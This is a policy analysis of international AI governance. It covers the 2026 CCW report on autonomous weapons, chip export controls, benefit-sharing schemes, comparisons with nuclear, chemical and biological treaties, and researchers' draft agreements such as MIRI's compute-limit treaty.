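A paragraph in the December draft would have required states to refrain from "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully. States could have kept the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy these afterwards. The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines has a similar exception. The paragraph would have gone further than Protocol IV, the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which does not restrict production or stockpiling.

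UNODA (2026) lists another working draft in June 2026, a draft report in July and a revision on 3 September, the day before the talks were due to end. In den Bosch had removed what appears to be the same paragraph from that revision. He explained in the meeting transcribed in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations, which he did not name, would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. But "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. For instance, a party to the mines convention must not make anti-personnel mines, and would not want a later text to suggest only that it should not make autonomous ones. He left the subject for possible negotiations on an instrument.

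Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, though Brazil expected future work to solve the problem. Armenia had wanted the report to cover transfers and the risk of diversion to other users. None of the four threatened to block the text over the deletion. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the draft as it stood, and Switzerland warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package.

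The text became weaker still before its adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability or traceability, and covers only international humanitarian law, not international law as a whole. The organisation names Russia and the United States among those that insisted on changes. Its disappointment is unsurprising because it is campaigning for a treaty, but Austria's delegate made a similar complaint about last-minute changes by "a few delegations". Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement, and that both it and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

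### What a rule on use means for civil research

The CCW report mainly governs how armies use weapons, so civil researchers have little to fear from it. If a university publishes software that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs, and a city uses it to count cars, the report restricts neither of them. If an army installs the same software on an armed drone that can choose and attack vehicles by itself, the limits apply to how the army uses the drone. A peaceful-use guarantee would therefore add almost nothing for the university, just as surgeons needed no exemption from the ban on blinding lasers.

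Restrictions on developing or supplying a technology affect civil users much more than restrictions on its use. Inspections under the NPT had this effect. An AI agreement that limited who could buy advanced chips or train large models would create a similar demand to protect civil users, because hospitals and universities use such chips and models. But regulating only use lets companies keep developing and selling the technology until an army deploys it, and an agreement without inspectors then depends on commanders to obey it.

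The report's description of an autonomous weapon may cover more systems than its rules do. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or function. A manufacturer therefore could not take a system outside the description by calling it a surveillance drone with an attack mode. Protocol IV, by contrast, applies only to lasers "specifically designed" to blind.

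In den Bosch explained that choosing a target also differs from choosing a type of target under the description. Soldiers may identify a particular formation of tanks and send a weapon against it. But if they only tell the weapon to look for tanks, and it decides which ones to attack, the weapon is autonomous under the description.

A capability test causes few problems for civil industry while the rules concern only use. The December draft described a weapon combined with "technological components", so software alone did not qualify. If negotiators bring back a ban on manufacture or transfer, a company that makes cameras or navigation software will want to know whether the ban covers selling components. A clause on peaceful uses would then matter much more than it does now.

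### The mandate of November 2026

Under the review conference's two-year mandate of November 2026, the experts are to recommend whether the new instrument should become a binding protocol to the CCW, according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

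Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for a protocol to be negotiated in one year.

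A vote might have gone the other way, since 70 of the CCW's 128 members already supported moving to negotiations in September, by the campaigners' count. But the CCW decides by consensus. Russia had told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Türkiye had said that the experts' work should not become a basis for any binding instrument.

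The talks could therefore end in 2028 with another non-binding text. Because they require consensus, any government that wants the 2019 wording on peaceful uses can also try to make it a condition of agreement. I expect more interest in such a clause if the talks return to manufacture and transfer.

### Access to civil AI

A country seeking access to AI may want compute, the specialised chips and data centres for training and running AI models. It may want model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. It may also want trained people or a share of the money. Benefit sharing means giving other states such things, often in return for their accepting limits.

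The UN General Assembly has made the broadest promises, but only for non-military AI. On 21 March 2024 it adopted without a vote an American draft resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Members called for help for developing countries so that they could share in the technology's benefits, and called on each other not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. This resolution, too, combines restraint with access, but a country that ignores the human rights paragraph does not lose its claim to help, and no country has to give up a weapon.

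On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft on building AI capacity, again without a vote. It encourages training, exchange of knowledge and help with infrastructure. It also favours a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which Chinese diplomats can cite against American chip controls, though only as a political argument. The resolution is a recommendation, weaker than even the "undertake to facilitate" clauses in the older weapons treaties, and it gives no legal claim to a buyer whose licence the US government refuses.

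In August 2025 the Assembly created a 40-member international scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first dialogue set for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. At the dialogues, governments, companies and researchers can discuss gaps in AI capacity alongside safety, human rights and open-source software. Military AI is again outside the remit. The meetings result in a summary by their co-chairs, so they cannot produce a commitment to supply chips or a binding limit on a model.

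The United States sponsored the first resolution but later became much less supportive of UN involvement. In September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. Since American companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI, the UN can do little to fulfil a promise of access without American cooperation.

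Funding is also uncertain. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The fund would be many times larger than the IAEA's yearly fund for technical cooperation but, like that fund, would rely on voluntary payments.

#### A binding convention without a weapons ban

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. States that ratify it must make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle.

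The convention exempts research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory can therefore train an experimental model without following the convention's rules, but it may lose the exemption if it tests the model on real benefit claimants. Members must also exchange useful information about AI where appropriate, and the convention encourages them to help other states join.

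These provisions are closer to a peaceful-use guarantee than anything in the UN resolutions, because they are part of a binding treaty. But the exchange covers information, not chips or model weights. The convention also excludes national defence, so it does not require any state to give up military AI and cannot reward one for doing so.

#### China's proposal

China published an action plan on global AI governance in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. To widen access, the plan supports shared computing infrastructure, open-source models, better data and training for developing countries. It also addresses restraint through risk assessment, safety testing and measures against misuse. Other governments have not committed to following it.

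At the same event, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

Such an organisation could do for AI some of what the IAEA's technical cooperation programme does for nuclear science. But the IAEA also carries out inspections, while China presented its organisation mainly as a means of cooperation and development. China has a commercial interest in the proposal, since developing countries that adopt Chinese models may buy Chinese cloud services and equipment to run them. The United States has a commercial interest in its own offers too. In July 2025 the US government began a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to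 friendly countries, while its AI action plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls against rivals.

### Chip export controls

The firmest official restraint on AI so far is the American licensing system for advanced chips. The US Commerce Department introduced broad controls on sales to China in October 2022, citing military modernisation and human rights abuses. It revised them a year later to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, had adapted to stay under the original limits.

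The revised controls depend on a number called total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China and certain other countries. Smaller chips with lower scores can also need a licence if their performance is high enough for their area, because a buyer could otherwise link many of them together.

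Like the IAEA's accounting for uranium, this test requires no judgement of motives. This disadvantages civil users, since a Chinese hospital that wants to analyse scans is subject to the same threshold as a missile laboratory. No treaty covers the trade, so the hospital's government cannot appeal to a provision like Article XI of the CWC, which limits trade restrictions between members.

#### The diffusion rule

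In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that came close to offering access in return for restraint. It sorted the world into three groups:

- 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely.
- About 120 other countries had quotas, each of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would normally receive none.

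A government in the middle group could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. Companies could obtain more chips if their data centres met security standards. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, to stop a buyer from obtaining a trained model instead of the chips.

Supporters could argue that the rule let most of the world have civil AI while making it harder to smuggle chips to China. Countries in the middle group, such as Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, had good reason to resent it, since they had no part in writing the conditions. Supplier groups often face the same complaint, though in this case a single country drew up the list.

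On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It called the rule too bureaucratic and bad for American diplomacy. A government can withdraw an offer of access in its own regulation whenever it wants, whereas a treaty party that dislikes Article IV of the NPT has to either persuade other parties to amend it or leave the treaty.

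The United States has since negotiated access country by country. In November 2025 it authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The Emirates had similarly accepted conditions for reactors in 2009. Such agreements can be specific and quick, but they do not guarantee other buyers equal terms.

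#### Sales to China and the new dialogue

American policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in July it let them resume. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

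A January 2026 rule put this into effect by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, at about 15,800, but its newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. Exporters must also show that American customers will still have enough chips, limit shipments to China to half of what they sell in the United States, and have an independent laboratory test the chips in the United States.

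China did not rush to buy. Its government had been pressing companies to use Chinese chips, partly because the United States could change its policy again. Nvidia's August 2026 revenue forecast still included no sales of data-centre chips to China.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about restraint. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The next exchange was due by November.

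The United States is the main chip supplier and China is its largest excluded customer, so a dialogue between them would be an obvious place to trade access to chips for limits on dangerous AI. But Washington had already offered China better chips in return for a quarter of the revenue, without asking it to accept any limits on its own AI development.

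## Studies that compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology

No treaty yet gives countries access to AI in exchange for restraint, so researchers have looked to treaties on older weapons for guidance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their subjects include the first attempts to control the bomb in the 1940s, deterrence, the IAEA and safety rules for nuclear power stations. Other researchers have compared several agreements or many technologies, which makes it easier to see whether a lesson applies beyond nuclear technology.

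### Five agreements and the case for sharing benefits

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA, the OPCW, the BWC, the START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States and Russia cut their long-range nuclear weapons under the START treaties, and the Wassenaar Arrangement is a supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use goods. For each of the five, the paper describes its purpose, the powers of its central body, how members make decisions, and a case in which a member broke the rules or was accused of breaking them.

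They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification. In their view, inspections were crucial to the effectiveness of the IAEA, the OPCW and the START treaties, while the lack of them weakened the BWC. They also concluded that agreements share benefits to encourage states to join or stay, as the IAEA and the OPCW do by helping with peaceful nuclear science and chemistry, and suggested that an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way.

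These examples show that the two bodies offer benefits, but not that any state joined to get them. A study testing that would have to compare what members and non-members stood to gain, and rule out their other motives. The START treaties suggest that such benefits are not always necessary, since the United States and Russia signed them to limit each other's arsenals and received no civil technology in return. Countries outside the NPT can also get IAEA aid, so the aid gives them little reason to join the treaty.

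Wasil and colleagues give a second argument for a body that promotes a technology as well as policing it. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, warned that an agency with purely negative duties would struggle to recruit good staff. An AI agency would need people who can judge what a new model can do, and would compete with companies to hire them. This argument holds even if benefit sharing attracts no additional members.

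### Telling uses apart and letting inspectors in

States sometimes fail to limit a weapon even when both sides would gain from a limit. In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, traced part of the difficulty to two properties of the technology:

- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civil use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how similar the civil and military production processes are, where states deploy it, and how quickly they can convert one version to the other.
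- Integration is how widely armed forces and the civil economy use the technology.

If a technology's civil and military uses look alike, other states need close inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is also in use everywhere, inspectors checking one weapon may learn about unrelated weapons and trade secrets. States can often manage one of these problems, but Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone" for arms control, because any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much.

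They tested the theory on 24 technologies, some of which, such as long-range rockets, they split into periods because their properties changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits.

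The data set lists technologies, not treaties. It has separate entries for nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and lasers and conventional explosives are the closest matches for the weapons the CCW covers.

| Technology | Treaty | Uses easy to tell apart? | Military use | Civil use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | NPT | No | Narrow | Narrow | Intrusive inspection |
| Chemical | CWC | No | Narrow | Wide | Intrusive inspection |
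| Biological, since 1953 | BWC | No | Narrow | Wide | Ban without verification |
| Lasers | CCW Protocol IV | Yes | Wide | Wide | Limits that states check with their own intelligence |
| Conventional explosives | CCW protocols on mines and munitions | Yes | Wide | Wide | Limits that states check with their own intelligence |

The theory fits the NPT well. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to look inside to tell which. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, and inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

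Inspectors under the CWC also have difficulty telling peaceful uses from military ones, and they visit an industry that supplies much of the economy. Chemical companies therefore pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. Chemical weapons had a narrow military role, which made inspection easier for armies to accept.

The CCW fits the theory less well. Protocol IV has no inspectors, as the theory would predict for a technology whose military versions are easy to recognise. But the hard question in the negotiations was how to distinguish a blinding laser from a military range-finder. Both are military devices, and the theory covers only the difference between military and civil use.

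The BWC raises a more serious doubt. Biological technology since 1953 has the same scores as chemical technology on every measure in the table, yet Vaynman and Volpe put biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. They place chemistry outside because chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. The two properties therefore can't by themselves explain why only the chemical treaty got inspectors. The reason may be that the size of a stock reveals little in biology, or that the United States rejected the BWC protocol in 2001.

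#### Where AI would fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military systems will probably look like civilian ones, and any difference would be in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. Because AI is likely to spread through both armed forces and business, governments would fear what else that access might reveal.

This is a forecast, since AI is not one of the 24 technologies and might not qualify for the data set. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, partly because states gain little from agreeing to limit them. They describe AI as an enabling technology too. If that is right, the evidence from drones and satellites may not apply well to AI in general, though it may apply better to a specific weapon that uses AI.

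The history of rockets also shows that a technology's position can change. Governments could try to change AI's position, for example by keeping the largest training runs in registered data centres that do nothing else. Inspectors there would learn less about a country's banks and hospitals than they would in a shared data centre.

Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour instead of possession where inspection is impossible. The CCW experts took much the same approach to autonomous weapons in their 2026 report. But under such rules, other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

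### The dispute over the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear model because of three differences. AI has uses in almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology matters politically mainly because of the bomb. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively. Even one old bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves.

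Their main argument follows from the second difference. They call the non-proliferation regime "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China despite American export controls. Chinese companies may eventually make equivalent chips, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that controls can slow the spread of AI but cannot stop it. They would rather adapt existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

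The point about the range of uses is strong, because a regime that treated every AI model as a possible weapon would burden many harmless users. The cartel argument is incomplete, because the nuclear regime also depends on restraint by countries that suppliers could no longer stop. Japan, for example, can make its own bomb material but has not built a bomb. The CWC also counts against the argument, because its inspections are useful even though many precursors of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial goods.

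Standards bodies also have a weakness, which is that a government seeking a military advantage from AI has much less reason to follow a common standard than an airline does. Airlines gain from following the same rules because their aircraft need to land abroad. The government would probably need some assurance that its rivals were following the standard too.

#### The case for controlling chips

Supporters of a compute-based regime answer that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield (2025) makes this argument in detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which was written in September 2024, before Horowitz and Kahn's article. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

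Belfield also answers the objection that AI is intangible software. The finished model is software, but training it requires a huge, visible industrial plant. If the trend continues, the largest training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. It would need about 5 gigawatts of electricity, comparable to the output of the largest nuclear power stations.

Under this proposal, an international agency would set safeguards, inspect data centres and help members share the benefits of AI. Only countries that complied with the safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would reward membership, much as the CWC does by barring members from selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the NPT and the CWC, with their inspectorates, as the best precedents for enforceable commitments on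 AI.

The supplier figures are good evidence against the claim that AI has no controllable input. But the argument assumes that the most capable models will keep needing much more compute. Belfield accepts that it would be far weaker if extra compute stopped improving models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers could spread one training run across many sites.

Two studies from April 2026 find limits even if the assumption holds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the IAEA as a template for AI and finds that the agency's authority rests on physical evidence, such as centrifuges that inspectors can count and isotopes they can measure. Evaluators can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one. Belfield relies on such evaluations to persuade governments that the danger is real. They may do that, but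 they are much less suited to certifying that a country's models are safe.

IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, so the difference between nuclear and AI verification is one of degree. But inspectors can check a country's declared uranium against its accounts, and nobody has an equivalent account of what an AI model can do.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts the comparison between chips and nuclear material because both are dual-use, expensive to produce, countable and dependent on a few suppliers. Its main concern is that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI is improving too quickly for its governance to take that long. It also cites a more hopeful view from the researcher Mauricio Baker, who thinks early preparation could make verifying AI agreements no harder than the problems nuclear arms control has already overcome.

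### Five points of comparison

Chips and model weights have such different properties that a single column for AI would be misleading.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI chips | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some precursors, many of them common | Very little; a sample can grow | Advanced chips, from few suppliers | None for copying; chips for running |
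| Ease of copying | Material cannot be copied | Each batch must be made | Organisms reproduce | Very hard | Perfect copies at almost no cost |
| Line between uses | Enrichment level helps; plants serve both uses | Purpose, with type and quantity as evidence | Purpose; quantity says little | The same chip serves both | The same model serves both |
| Who owns the capability | Mostly states and regulated utilities | Companies in most countries | Companies, universities, hospitals | A few large companies and some states | A few developers, or anyone if published |
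| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Fast | A new generation every year or two | Months |

A government can keep its treaty promises more easily when it already controls the facilities the treaty covers. In 1968 states owned or closely supervised most nuclear plants, so a government that signed the NPT already controlled most of what it was opening to inspection. CWC members had to pass laws that made private companies declare their chemicals. An AI treaty would require similar laws, but unlike in the chemical industry, a handful of companies would hold most of the relevant equipment and expertise.

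Those companies, and the governments that depend on them, would also have more to lose. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight points, including strategic value. It argues that AI's combined military and commercial value creates far stronger incentives to compete than in any earlier case of arms control. That is probably right about the leading AI companies. But it calls the economic incentives for nuclear development weak, which is true of warheads but not of power stations, as the United Arab Emirates' multi-billion-dollar reactor order shows. It is fairer to compare AI with the whole nuclear industry, which makes the gap in economic incentives smaller.

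#### How far open-weight models lag behind

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for others to download. Its lag is the time since a closed model, available only through its owner, first reached the same score. In 2026 the estimates ranged from about three to seven months:

- On a general index of ability, Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.
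- On the length of task a model can complete, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models.
- On cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives its result as four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.
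- On a visual test about assembling furniture, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- For two recent models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated lags of 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 177 days (Amazon Ergo) on 3 December.

The longer lag on cyber skills matters most for security, because those skills are closer to weapons than the abilities a general score measures. Even so, if companies keep releasing weights as they do now, an ability that appears in a closed model will usually be available for download within a year. A treaty that controlled chips but let companies publish their best models would therefore only briefly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. But the lag depends on what companies choose to publish, and it would grow quickly if the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing weights.

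A downloaded model is also of little use without hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. Other software can run it on eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, though heavy use requires more. Models that fit on a single server or chip score noticeably lower. Chip controls therefore still limit how many people a country can serve with a copied model, but eight chips are hard to track when a single company can get approval to buy tens of thousands.

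### Chips as nuclear material, weights as biological knowledge

Chips suit the IAEA's accounting methods better than liquid plutonium does, because inspectors can count them one by one. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 registered chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 500, its books should show 11,500. If inspectors find 11,450, then 50 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the gap. Fifty chips are far too few to train a leading model, but they could be enough to run a copy of one.

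Other nuclear practices could carry over, including seals, cameras, and making supply conditional on inspection. Chips would be harder for customs officers to detect than nuclear material, because they give off no radiation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this point and adds that chips do the processing rather than being the material processed. In that respect, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium.

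The difference affects what an inspector can learn. A sample of uranium shows how far someone has enriched it, but a chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has analysed hospital scans, so inspectors would need evidence of how the owner used it. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor doesn't learn what the chip is computing.

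Model weights have more in common with biological knowledge and living cultures. A laboratory that gives away a culture still has its own, and the recipient can make more, as with weights. One copy is enough, so the quantity someone holds does not reveal their purpose, and no supplier can be sure of getting every copy back. A country that supplies reactor fuel can at least refuse the next delivery, but the American collection that sent anthrax cultures to Iraq in the 1980s had no way to undo the shipment.

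AI model weights may be easier to use than biological knowledge. A reader of a scientific paper about a dangerous microbe still needs laboratory skill, and often a lot of practice. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, someone with moderate expertise in machine learning can use published weights and avoid the enormous cost of training. But bacteria need only cheap nutrients to grow, while a large model needs expensive chips.

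How well a supplier can enforce a peaceful-use guarantee therefore depends heavily on which part of AI a country receives. A supplier can attach inspections to a shipment of chips and withhold later shipments if the buyer breaks the terms. If it runs the model in its own data centre and sells access, it can cut off a customer who misuses the model. Once it hands over the weights, it must rely almost entirely on the recipient's promise to use them peacefully.

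### What an analogy can establish

Hatz argues that critics of the nuclear analogy often wrongly judge it only as a template, and so conclude that it is useless because AI and nuclear technology differ. Many of the 43 works use the analogy for other purposes: to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, or to make ambitious proposals respectable.

Learning from failure is the most convincing of these uses. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. China could respond the same way to a proposal that locked in an American lead in AI, however different the technologies are.

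An analogy can also show that something is possible. The NPT and the CWC showed that governments can agree to let foreign inspectors into a valuable civil industry. But one or two successes do not tell us how likely another is. Nobody can test whether the 1968 NPT would have attracted as many members without Article IV. Hatz notes that historians of nuclear control have only one case to study.

The choice of comparison also affects the answer. Horowitz and Kahn find chips easier to obtain than bomb material, while Belfield finds them harder to obtain than the equipment on a suppliers' list, and both can be right. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model partly because AI researchers already understand the ideas and because using several models would fragment its argument. Those reasons are fair for a short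 position paper, but they don't show that the nuclear case fits best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that another researcher, Michael Vermeer, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found no perfect match.

Comparing one rule at a time is more useful. A register of chips depends on inspectors being able to count hardware, so the IAEA's experience is relevant. The nuclear record is discouraging for a promise to keep model weights secret, because Soviet spies stole important secrets from the wartime bomb project despite its tight security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate, even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos.

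## Draft agreements and a trial clause for AI

Researchers have drafted several AI agreements that combine limits with promises of access, but no government has adopted one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention gives its signatories no duties specific to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The researchers' drafts specify details that diplomats have avoided, such as the maximum size of a training run and who may approve an exception.

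### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft, written for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone.

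Under Article I, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". The draft defines this as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the practical limits apply to the amount of computation used in training. The general ceiling is 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic on a chip. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Article II treats unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

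The guarantee is more scattered. In the preamble, the parties seek to "preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". Article VIII makes research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general abilities. Other articles determine what a member could actually do:

| Activity | Rule | Who decides |
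|---|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Nobody |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine | Technical body |
| Further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Technical body may change the threshold |
| Selling AI chips to a member | Presumption of approval | Technical body |
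| Selling chip-making equipment to a member | No presumption | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Selling either to a non-member | Presumption of denial | Technical body |

At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. A Brazilian hospital that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Brazil would accept the same limits as those two countries without the same vote, which is likely to cause resentment, as supplier groups have.

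Members also have to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The researchers chose the number by calculating how long such a cluster would need to reach the training thresholds:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use)

An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At half capacity, 16 of them reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do small training runs, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

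The draft lets members buy and use AI but does not entitle them to help. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through all fifteen articles and mentions no duty to supply a poorer member with chips, models or money. The agreement aims to stop general models from becoming much more capable, so the guarantee mainly protects AI that already exists and would disappoint a country that joined hoping for better models.

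The draft still gives states a stronger incentive to join than the NPT does, because non-members would normally be unable to buy chips at all. They could rent computing power in a member country, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too. The draft also addresses a weakness that North Korea exposed in the NPT. A state must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the other members may use that time to ensure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

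### Who would grant access

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the NPT and the CWC. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues instead examine what countries could receive: resources for developing AI, such as compute and data; access to finished systems; or a share of the profits. These would come mostly from the United States, China and their companies. A "Grand Bargain" could make access conditional on accepting common safety standards.

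*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by the Oxford researchers Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), proposes one scheme that combines redistribution and technology transfer with "non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities". It promises fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", so the value of the promise would depend on who judges what is safe.

Under a club model, members would judge each other. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses making access to the most advanced chips conditional on joining a system of compute oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar system in which states would need a certificate, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

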